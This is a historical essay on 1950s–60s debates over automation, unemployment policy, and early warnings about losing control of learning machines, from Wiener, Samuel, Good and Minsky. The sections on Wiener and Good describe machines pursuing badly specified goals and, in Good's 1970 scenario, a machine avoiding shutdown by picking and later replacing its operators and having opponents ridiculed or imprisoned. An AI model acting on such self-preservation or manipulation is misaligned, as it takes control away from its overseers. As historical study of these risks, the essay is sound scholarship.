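The town needs five trenches a day and as many processed invoices as it can get. If the machine does everything, it spends a quarter of the day digging and processes 750 invoices. If the worker digs the trenches, the machine can process invoices all day and finish 1,000. The town gains 250 invoices a day by employing the worker, who could process at most 50 in that time. The machine digs four times as fast, but each trench it digs displaces 50 invoices, compared with 10 for the worker. The worker therefore has a comparative advantage in digging, which is why Simon expected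 people to keep working on rough ground.

The example assumes that machine time is scarce. If the town could instead rent as many of these machines as it liked for $20 a day each, a machine could dig the five trenches in a quarter of a day, so nobody would pay the worker more than $5 to dig them. A day of invoices would earn the worker even less, since a machine could do them for $1. The worker would still have a comparative advantage in digging, but would earn at most $5 a day from it, which is too little for someone who needs $10 a day to live.

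Wiener had this case in mind with the steam shovel, so his economics were compatible with Simon's. They disagreed about how cheap and plentiful the machines would be. In a 1966 letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon wrote that the world's economic problems, for that generation and the next, were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". He thought the "bogeyman of automation" used up worry that people should save for population, poverty, the bomb and their own neuroses.

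Comparative advantage explains which jobs people will do if there is enough spending to employ everyone, but it does not ensure that there will be enough. American unemployment had been drifting upwards since the Korean War, so by the early 1960s a shortfall in spending was a practical concern. Time's *Labor* reported that George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO, told the union federation's convention that automation was "rapidly becoming a curse to our society".

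### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum arguing that abundance had already arrived. The committee named three revolutions, in weapons, in human rights and in cybernation, its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. It wrote that cybernation was producing "a system of almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor".

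The committee argued that most people in an industrial economy get the money to buy goods from their jobs. If machines took those jobs, people without wages could not buy what the machines made, so factories would stand idle and more workers would lose their wages. The committee concluded that the link between jobs and income was breaking. It asked the government to guarantee every individual and family an adequate income "as a matter of right", in place of the existing patchwork of unemployment insurance and relief.

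Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* names W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science writer Gerald Piel and the economist Robert Theobald as the people who prepared the text. Its 35 signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal, the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin, Michael Harrington, who had written a famous book on American poverty, and the student activists Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin. None of the four men who had proposed the Dartmouth meeting signed. Wiener, whose ideas run throughout the memorandum, had died four days before the date on its covering letter.

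The committee's evidence was mixed. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the postwar average, but three years is a short time, and output per hour usually rises quickly when an economy is recovering from a recession, as the American one then was. The committee's point about hidden unemployment was stronger. The official count of about 4 million left out people who had given up looking for work, and the committee thought that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and did not have them. It also reported that a durable machine might cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced. That figure matters most for Simon's argument because it bears on whether machines were becoming cheap enough to push wages below what people can live on, though one favourable case cannot settle that for a whole economy.

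The committee's practical proposals were less radical than its theory. It called for 100,000 more teachers a year, up to a million new homes a year and at least $2 billion a year of public works, all of which would create ordinary jobs. In a footnote, Theobald and James Boggs, another signatory, objected that these measures suited the old economy of scarcity better than the new economy. The committee also wanted to encourage cybernation while using the government's licensing powers to regulate its speed and direction.

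### The 1966 commission

The federal government was already planning an inquiry. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution mentioned the proposed commissions in its covering letter and predicted that they would fall short. The U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower held a hearing on the plan in July, recorded in *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964), and Johnson signed the law creating the commission in August. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* later wrote that the commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

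The commission's fourteen members included Reuther and two other union leaders, the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers, because IBM sold them.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the idea that the country was close to a glut that would make jobs obsolete. It found that technical change had sped up, but without a "sharp break". Output per hour of work in the private economy grew by about 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3.2% a year from 1947 to 1965. Excluding farming, the growth rate rose only from 2% to 2.5%. The commission did not consider this trivial. At 2% a year, output per hour doubles in 36 years, and at 3% in about 24, not much more than half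 a working life.

The commission then explained that unemployment rises unless output grows about as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. Its figures for the mid-1960s showed productivity growing by 2.8% a year across the whole economy and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours were falling by 0.3% or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by a little over 4% a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4% a year, because people, firms and government together were not spending enough. The commission blamed this slow growth for the general level of unemployment. Technology, which in the commission's phrase "eliminates jobs, not work", helped to decide which workers lost their jobs, as it had in the refineries.

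Recent events strongly supported this explanation. Congress had cut taxes in 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% while firms went on buying computers. If machines had been making workers permanently unemployable, extra spending should not have put so many of them back to work. Military spending on Vietnam was also starting to reduce unemployment, but that too was extra spending, so its effect is not evidence for the rival theory.

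Despite this calm diagnosis, the commission wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, beginning with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. It called for a minimum family income and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the tax authorities would pay families below a certain income instead of taxing them. Its other main recommendations were free public education for fourteen years, a national computer system to match people with jobs, and permanent help for families who had to leave declining areas.

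The Triple Revolution memorandum proposed an income floor on the grounds that paid work was disappearing. The commission also wanted one, but because some people could not work and a richer country could afford to support them. Reuther and four colleagues complained in a joint comment that the commission's report lacked a "tone of urgency", while two of the industrialists thought it gave technology too little credit.

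The commission kept to the ten-year outlook Congress had asked for. Its findings are strong evidence against the claim that cybernation had already broken the economy by 1964, but much weaker evidence against Wiener's general argument, which depends on how cheaply machines will eventually do what people do.

### Why jobs drew a commission and loss of control did not

People who followed the debates about automation and jobs could also have come across the fear that machines would defy human wishes. In 1949 Wiener wrote an essay for the *New York Times*, which did not print it. John Markoff published extracts there almost 64 years later. In them Wiener warns that routine factory workers may not be worth hiring at any price, and that every degree of independence people give to a learning machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", an idea he developed more fully in 1960. The popular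 press also covered this fear. *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine interview with Wiener, appeared alongside remarks by the MIT computer scientist Robert Fano, who compared a computer to a knife that is dangerous only in irresponsible hands.

This was probably partly because unemployment was easy to measure. The government published unemployment figures, and economists could compare them with figures for output and productivity to see whether automation was responsible. There was no such number for how well people controlled their machines.

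Unemployment also had victims, and they had organisations to represent them. The CIO held its 1955 conference to get a congressional investigation, and employers had good reason to attend and argue back. Nobody had lost wages to a machine that defied its operators, so there was no similar pressure to discuss that danger. The computing profession did not supply it, even when it turned to social questions. A large computer conference in the autumn of 1965 devoted its closing day to the effects of computing on society, and FJCC (1965), its proceedings, explains that the organisers invited nine speakers from outside data processing to discuss them. Earlier that year, at a Caltech panel, *Computers and Humanity* (1965), a vice president of General Electric began with the question he said people raised most often, whether computers would cause unemployment.

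Governments also had familiar remedies for unemployment, such as tax cuts, training and unemployment insurance, and the Employment Act of 1946 had already made jobs a federal responsibility in the United States. It was much less clear what legislators could do about machines that learn.

The ten-year limit would have excluded machines that could outwit their owners in any case, because no such machines were in commercial development. The commission estimated that a major discovery could take 14 years to reach even small-scale commercial use, and perhaps five more to have a large effect on the economy. It inferred that most of the inventions that would matter by 1976 were already being developed commercially.

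## The 1960 dispute between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel

In May 1960, Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people could lose control of machines that learn. His main example was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in *Science* that September that machines have no will of their own and do only what programmers tell them.

### How the checkers program learned

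In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (IBM's research journal, July 1959), Samuel estimated that working through every possible game of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three billion choices a second. His program instead looked ahead a few moves, usually at least three, and further when pieces were about to be captured. It scored the positions at the end of each line of play, then worked backwards on the assumption that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. It spent about thirty seconds on a move.

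The program scored a position by measuring several features, each as a difference between the two sides, multiplying each by a weight for its importance, and adding the results. The most important feature was piece advantage, or how many more pieces the program had than its opponent, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Others included mobility (how freely the pieces can move) and control of the centre. The version that learned to adjust its weights used 16 features at a time besides piece advantage. It drew them from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied and kept replacing the least useful ones.

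An example with invented numbers shows how learning can change which move the program chooses. Suppose the program uses three features and must choose between move A, which captures a piece, and move B, which captures nothing but leaves its own pieces freer to move.

| Feature | Weight before learning | Weight after learning | Position after move A | Position after move B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece advantage | 8 | 8 | +1 | 0 |
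| Mobility | 1 | 4 | −1 | +2 |
| Control of the centre | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |

Before learning, move A scores 8 − 1 + 2 = 9 and move B scores 2, so the program takes the piece. After learning, move A scores 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 and move B scores 8, so the program chooses mobility over taking the piece.

To find better weights, the program compared, at each turn, the score it had given the position on its previous turn with the score it now got by looking ahead. Suppose a position had a mobility of +2 and nothing else in its favour, so that it scored 2 with the old weights, and one turn later the look-ahead gave 10. The first score was probably too low, which suggests that mobility deserved more weight. One case is weak evidence, so the program kept a running record of how often each feature had pointed in the same direction as the error. It gave the largest adjustable weight to the feature with the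 best record and scaled the others accordingly.

Samuel also had the program play against itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over its weights. When Alpha had three black marks for losing, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a mediocre set. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12, and people who played against it towards the end described it as better than average. After Samuel fixed some faults, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in a new series of 28. He reported that the program learned to play better than he did in eight or ten hours of play.

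The program could not change the weight on piece advantage, because that weight defined its task. Samuel pointed out that if the programmer reversed the weight's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them. He explained in a footnote that the programmer had to fix part of the scoring in advance because the learning method looks for weights that make earlier scores agree with later ones, and a program could achieve perfect agreement by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. So Samuel knew in 1959 that a learning program could do very well by its own measure and still be useless at checkers.

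### Wiener's argument

Wiener had first made his case in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science on science and human welfare. A newspaper clipping reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* has the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", though Wiener's argument does not depend on the machines being evil.

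Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, and so must always remain under human control. He replied that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". Samuel's checkers program could beat him after 10 to 20 hours of practice, and people who played against it said that it showed originality in its tactics and in the weights it arrived at.

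Wiener then argued that people might understand a machine's actions too late to prevent a disaster. He granted that they could eventually understand anything a machine does, but said they might need years to understand what it had done in seconds. He compared the supervisor of such a machine to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at the right moment. Wiener explained that a switch might not be enough, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand because the nerves do not signal where the legs are.

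Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. A machine can learn checkers from thousands of games, but it could not learn from thousands of nuclear wars, because even a few would probably leave no one alive to program it. The armed forces would have to train it on war games, as they train officers, and someone would have to write rules for who wins. If those rules left out something the country cared about, the machine might find a policy that won under the rules but destroyed the country. Learning makes this more likely, since a machine with a fixed plan cannot find a winning policy that its designers overlooked.

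In a milder example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt. By the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, he has an enormous stock of bottles that nobody wants. The example illustrates a badly chosen goal better than it illustrates excessive speed, since six months gave the owner plenty of time to check his stock. A human manager paid by the bottle might do the same thing. Of Wiener's examples, only the war machine clearly combines a bad goal with speed and an irreversible result.

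Wiener took other illustrations from stories in which magic follows requests literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A Roman slaveholder wanted a slave who was both clever enough to help him and obedient. But "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Wiener supposed that many a Greek philosopher had ended up directing his less intelligent Roman owner. He expected the same difficulty with machines as they became more capable. This is the weakest part of the article, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own and Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine would. He could have argued that people who depend on a cleverer adviser cannot easily check the advice, whether or not the adviser wants anything, but he did not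 spell this out.

Wiener concluded that if we use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to interfere, we need to make certain beforehand that the "purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, correctly credits him with tracing the danger to the difficulty of matching that purpose to actual human preferences, but it leaves out his condition that people cannot interfere in time. Wiener was afraid of a badly chosen goal combined with a machine too fast to stop. Either problem alone would be tolerable, because people could stop the machine in time or its goal would be right.

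Wiener offered few remedies. He wrote that our understanding of machines should develop as fast as their performance, and that scientists should use their full imagination to examine where new techniques might lead. He admitted this would be hard, because science develops over generations and an individual scientist sees only a small part of the process. The article contains no method for testing a goal and no proposal to slow a machine down or keep one away from weapons.

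### Samuel's reply

Samuel's reply, whose title called it a refutation, appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer also wrote. Samuel argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

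Samuel had some excuse for thinking that Wiener was attributing wills to machines. In his May article, Wiener cited Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind and said that this catastrophe was coming "nearer and nearer". He had written this way for years. In an unpublished 1949 essay, excerpted in Vice, he warned that the genie "will not willingly go back in the bottle" and that people had no reason to expect it to be well disposed to them.

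Samuel's choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion would not have troubled Wiener much. Cybernetics explained people and machines in the same terms, so he could have agreed that people are in some sense mechanical without conceding that machines were harmless.

### Did the two men disagree?

Wiener's examples hold even if Samuel was right that machines have no will or intentions of their own. The bottle factory would still go bankrupt, because its owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them. The war machine would still win on points and lose the country. Both machines do exactly what people told them to do, and the harm comes from the difference between what people wrote down and what they wanted. Samuel's argument rules out a machine that rebels against its instructions, but Wiener's warning requires only bad instructions and a supervisor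 who notices too late.

Samuel's own checkers program could have illustrated Wiener's argument. With one sign reversed, it would play give-away checkers, and practice would make it worse at the game its programmer intended. It would do this without a will of its own, and its aim would still come from the programmer. Samuel's admission that a machine can derive "subsidiary intentions" from its instructions also supports Wiener, because the programmer may not have anticipated those intentions. For example, a machine instructed to win a war game can derive the subsidiary aim of striking first, even if nobody specified it.

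In comparing machines to slaves, Wiener did suggest that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not remain obedient, and Samuel could reasonably ask where its contrary wishes would come from.

Part of the dispute depends on what it means to "put in" something. Samuel meant that everything a machine does follows from its program and data, which is true of the checkers program. Wiener was concerned with what the programmer can foresee. A programmer can write every line of a program without knowing what will follow from it. Samuel's 1959 paper describes behaviour that he had to watch the program to discover, although he had put in all its causes. In the early experiments, a detail in how the program saved its scores made the weights swing back and forth, like an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback. Bad play by opponents misled the learning procedure. New features came to dominate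 the scoring on too little evidence, and in the first 28 games at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point.

### What a learning program could do in 1960

Samuel could keep the program under control by watching it, though, which is a strong point in his favour. When the learning went wrong, he could stop it, restore an earlier set of weights by hand and change the procedure. Wiener wrote that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers, but a program can beat its maker at a board game and still be under his control. The checkers program could only choose moves and report them on lights and a printer. If Samuel had reversed the sign on piece advantage by mistake, he would probably have noticed within a game and lost an evening's work.

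The program's abilities were also very limited, and Wiener was one of the people who overestimated them. It could not invent features, and Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. After 28 games it had still not learned to win an endgame with two kings against one in a corner. Every new application would have needed a new program. John McCarthy and Edward Feigenbaum's obituary, *Arthur Samuel*, says that he did the best work of the period in making computers learn from experience. But in 1967 Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* described the program as "still unable to outplay checker masters". The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* calls it a monumental achievement that "never lived up to the billing that it received", and says the billing led researchers to think of checkers as solved and neglect it for over 25 years.

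Monitoring programs takes more work now that they do more. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company saw during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, and that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

Samuel and Wiener agreed on what a learning program needs. In 1959 Samuel listed the requirements, which included a definite goal, known rules, and at least one intermediate measure, such as piece advantage, that the programmer knows to be a good sign. He remarked that many economically important problems lack definite, known rules, which was a reason to expect learning programs to spread slowly beyond games. Wiener saw a danger in the same lack of rules, because people who wanted a machine to handle war or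 business would be tempted to make up a measure of success. Samuel's optimism was reasonable if they waited until they had a good measure, but Wiener did not expect them to.

### Wiener's later versions

Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book on cybernetics and religion that he finished in August 1963. The book was widely read, according to Hong. In it, Wiener asks whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature, as God does against the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. He thought Samuel had done so, because the program Samuel created beat him fairly consistently for a while. Wiener added that Samuel was no expert and had learned to win again with some practice.

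Wiener answered the objection that the designer builds in all the machine's intelligence. He agreed that this is true in one sense, but denied that the designer must have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen them, he would have beaten his program easily. This does not follow, because someone who knows exactly how a calculator works will still lose to it at long division, and Samuel's program could examine far more positions than he could. The unexpected faults that Samuel found in his early experiments are much better evidence for Wiener's point.

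The book is more convincing about goals. Wiener defined a learning system as one that changes how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some "criterion of merit". Without a criterion, it has nothing to learn. His example was the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the balls are hedgehogs that keep unrolling and the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules. Nobody can learn to win it, because winning has no meaning. War and business have no agreed rules either, but people can write some and then treat them as games. Wiener suspected that somebody was already treating war this way to decide when to press what he called the "Great Push Button".

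In February 1964, less than a month before he died, Wiener told the interviewer for *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", because people would be tempted to leave everything to "Tin Mike", his name for the machine. He said that if people let machines become smarter than they were, it would be suicide, not assassination, and that machines would not declare war unless people created a system that allowed them to. None of this requires a machine with a will, and Samuel could have agreed with most of it.

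Wiener kept to his argument about goals. He said that anyone who programs a computer to win a war should make sure the criterion is what they really want "and not a formalization of what you want". He thought it was foolish to rely on such a criterion for nuclear war, because nobody had any experience of one. This time he also suggested using machines to work out what would happen if people pushed the button in many different circumstances, and to tell them when not to push it instead of when to push it. Such a machine would still depend on untested assumptions about nuclear war, but a person would have a chance to question its answer.

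### Samuel's later versions

Samuel wrote his 1962 article *Artificial Intelligence* for a journal of political and social science, and began its summary by saying that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He expected AI to reduce technological unemployment. The article is now better known for its account of learning. In *Arthur Samuel and the ‘Frontier of Automation’*, Strick van Linschoten (2021) traces present-day machine learning to that account.

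The 1962 article also contains what Samuel called a paradox, that people must be smarter than a machine to make one that appears smarter than they are. In his 1983 talk on the history of AI, he quoted this as "the proper answer" to people who fear that machines will eventually dominate. But his own program is evidence against it, because he was a weak checkers player and the program played better than he did. He needed to know how to make a machine improve, which is a different skill from playing checkers well. In the same talk he described computers as "obedient servants" that have no instinctive desires but will learn if people tell them to and tell them how. Wiener's warning applies to obedient machines too, since the machinery in his bottle factory did exactly what it was told.

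Samuel, then at Stanford, returned to Wiener in March 1981, after P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, asked him to comment on Wiener's 1952 paper "The Future of Automatic Machinery". In his covering letter, Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that it was very difficult to write a satisfactory review. He called the 1952 paper "level-headed" but found "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in the *Science* article and other late work. He called it an irony of fate that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In a draft passage, he added that people who shared Wiener's view were doing science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

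The previous twenty years gave Samuel some support. Computers had become useful in many fields, the automatic factory was arriving more slowly than Wiener had expected, and machines had not come to dominate people. But no government is known to have let a learning machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons, so the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that doing so would have been safe.

In his comments, Samuel also quoted Wiener's statement in the 1952 paper that the dangers of the machine are not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid but thought Wiener had later abandoned it. Yet it describes the main examples in the 1960 article quite well. In the war game, for instance, people choose the rules badly, and the machine acts on their mistake before anyone notices.

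## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1970

While Wiener and Samuel argued about machines that people design, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, asked what would happen once machines did the designing. In a book review printed in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951), he wrote that machines would probably go from being man's intellectual inferior to his superior when they could do their own programming. He developed the idea in four texts over the next twenty years.

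### The IBM lecture

On 17 December 1958 Good gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM printed it the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Nearly all of its seventeen pages are about brains and the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine form its own concepts. Good was sympathetic, but he reported that Rosenblatt had withdrawn his early mathematical results, and he said that the new ones were wrong too.

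Only the last two paragraphs discuss consequences. Good supposed that people would one day design a machine good enough to design a better one, perhaps at a cost of $100 million. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur," he wrote. Machines would take over every problem in science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He therefore thought it important to "give them the aim of serving human beings". Wiener reached a similar conclusion about a machine's purpose in his Chicago lecture a year later, but neither man explained how to give a machine such an aim.

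Good did propose one safeguard, which was to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers. He thought that an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so the world might pass very quickly from having no good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He considered simulation especially important because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The proposal suited IBM, where he presented it, because IBM made the computers, and it required researchers only to continue what many of them were already doing. But Good was right that programs on ordinary computers could be useful while still very limited, as DENDRAL showed within fifteen years.

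### One machine under the United Nations

Good's 1962 essay on the social implications of AI appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology he edited with two colleagues. About a third of the essay concerns what would happen after people built an intelligent machine, and the rest is mainly about how to build one.

Good proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, people could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it about its own workings and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance so fast that human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

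Good expected such machines to give political and economic advice, which people would need because the machines' existence would cause so many problems. He thought the machines would have to be properly motivated. One objection was that a machine cannot have motives because it feels neither pleasure nor pain. Good answered that a homing missile already behaves as if it had them. This was a better answer to Samuel than Wiener's comparison with slaves, because a missile homing in on someone is dangerous whether or not it has a will.

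The essay's main safeguard was that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Good thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and "presumably decide to connect themselves together". He called this a possible route to world government and joked, "Oracles of the world unite!" The scenario undermines his safeguard, because machines that can decide to merge are no longer under the control of the governments that built them, and the United Nations would have no obvious way to take charge of the result.

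### The 1965 paper

The most famous version of the idea grew out of talks to brain researchers in Los Angeles in October 1962 and to electrical engineers the following January. Good (1965) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by asserting that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that it could design better machines than itself, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

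All this takes up about one of the roughly fifty pages before the references, and most of the rest concern memory and meaning in the brain. Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that a thought is the activity of a large assembly of neurons. He suggested that different assemblies share smaller groups of neurons, which he called subassemblies. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons. People would teach it much as they would a child, partly by reward and punishment.

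Good didn't connect this design with his condition about docility, but it makes the condition harder to meet. Samuel had fixed the purpose of his checkers program in a single weight that he could look up. A machine that learned its aims through reward and punishment would hold them somewhere among millions of connections, and its teachers could judge them only by watching what it did. The condition is also somewhat circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on how to control it only if it was already docile, and they would be less able than the machine to judge that advice.

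Good also tried to estimate the machine's value. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would provide more than about a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On these figures, the money would be well spent even if the chance of success were only one in a billion.

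By the same arithmetic, if the machine could do a megakeynes of harm, it would be worth spending £100 million to reduce the chance of that harm by one in a billion. Good's numbers therefore justified spending as much on safeguards research as he hoped would be spent on building the machine, but he used them only to argue for building it.

Good mentioned that the human race might become redundant, that a machine might feel pain, and that it might be wrong to dismantle an obsolete one. He wrote that these remarks might seem fanciful to some readers but were "very real and urgent" to him.

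### The steps of the argument

The argument for an intelligence explosion can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than any person.
3. Each new machine will be a better designer than the last, and the improvements will not shrink or become much harder to find.
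4. The machines will go on designing successors, and nothing will prevent anyone from building them.
5. Therefore, machine intelligence will rise quickly to a level far above human intelligence.

Good's argument assumes that design is an intellectual activity, that the machine excels at it, and that its returns do not diminish. The machine's skill at design follows from his definition, but he gave little reason to believe the empirical claim that returns do not diminish.

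Suppose, for illustration, that the first machine has an ability of 100 and designs a successor with an ability of 110. If each gain is half the one before (10, 5, 2.5 and so on), no machine ever gets past 120. If each gain is instead 10% larger than the one before (10, 11, 12.1 and so on), the latest machine after 25 improvements is more than ten times as able as the first. The machines far surpass people in both cases, because Good defined the first one that way. But if the gains shrink, there is no explosion, and people might have time to get used to a machine that stays roughly as it is.

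There are good reasons to expect diminishing returns in at least some cases. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* points out that a complex device has many parts, so even a huge improvement to one part usually improves the whole only a little, and each further improvement to that part helps less. A machine that designs circuits brilliantly might still have to wait for factories, materials and experiments.

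Good had considered a limit of this kind in a note to his 1962 essay. He suggested that a brain above a certain size might have organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", as businesses and countries can be too large. He nevertheless thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. An editor was less confident, and warned in a note at the end of the essay that some problems, such as psychical research, might hold up even an excellent machine for a very long time.

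Good's best argument that machines could surpass human intelligence was about cost. B. V. Bowden, a British scientist, had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. Even if he was right, his argument covers only one step beyond human ability, and an intelligence explosion would require many.

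Philosophers and AI theorists took up the question decades later. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, frames the question as how much more intelligent machines can become by using the intelligence they already have to improve themselves, which he considers an open problem.

### The 1970 paper and the proposed association

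Good's dates became vaguer. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or sometime between about 1972 and 1988. This guess assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In the 1965 paper he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody built one by then.

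Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected the ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. The paper appeared in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. Its thirteen pages also covered many possible applications of computers and their history, which Good divided into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. One application was "press-button peace", a scheme for international cooperation by computer.

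The paper also contains Good's fullest discussion of control. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, reprints the main passages. Good wrote that even if there was only a small chance of getting the machine soon, the repercussions would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to think about them. He had made this argument about large stakes and small chances in 1965, and here he applied it to the dangers as well. He hoped people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he wanted someone to start an association for the purpose.

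Good then explained why being ready to switch the machine off might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people would have to watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

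Turing had proposed turning off the power at strategic moments, and Wiener had pointed out that an operator might not know when to do it. Good added that the machine might influence who the operators were and what they wanted. He showed how each step would make the next one easier, and most of the steps need only a machine whose advice people are used to taking. He explained less well why the machine would try to stay switched on. One possible answer is that a machine can achieve little while it is off, so almost any aim would give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

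Good thought some outcomes were worse than a machine takeover. If people died out and the machines were not conscious, the result would be what he called a "zombie world", complex but pointless. He gave this world a value of zero. He thought societies in which most people live in misery so that a few can live in luxury were worse, because their value was negative. He could therefore worry about a takeover and still find other problems more urgent.

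### Minsky and Fredkin

In September 1966 Marvin Minsky made a similar argument to a much larger audience, in an article on AI for *Scientific American*. The magazine's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that to improve itself substantially, a program would need some understanding of how it solved problems and some ability to recognise an improvement. With a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve. He wrote that existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but that once people wrote one that could really improve itself, "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin.

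Minsky's account of how self-improvement would start is more specific than Good's, and more specific than the three sentences on the subject in the Dartmouth proposal, which Minsky had signed eleven years before. However, he wrote only part of a sentence about control. He thought that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep some sort of control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to".

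The magazine titled the passage "A Veiled Warning" fifty years later. Readers in the 1960s could just as easily take the passage as encouragement, and at least some did. *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, an engineering article apparently from the late 1960s, quotes Minsky on self-improvement to encourage designers.

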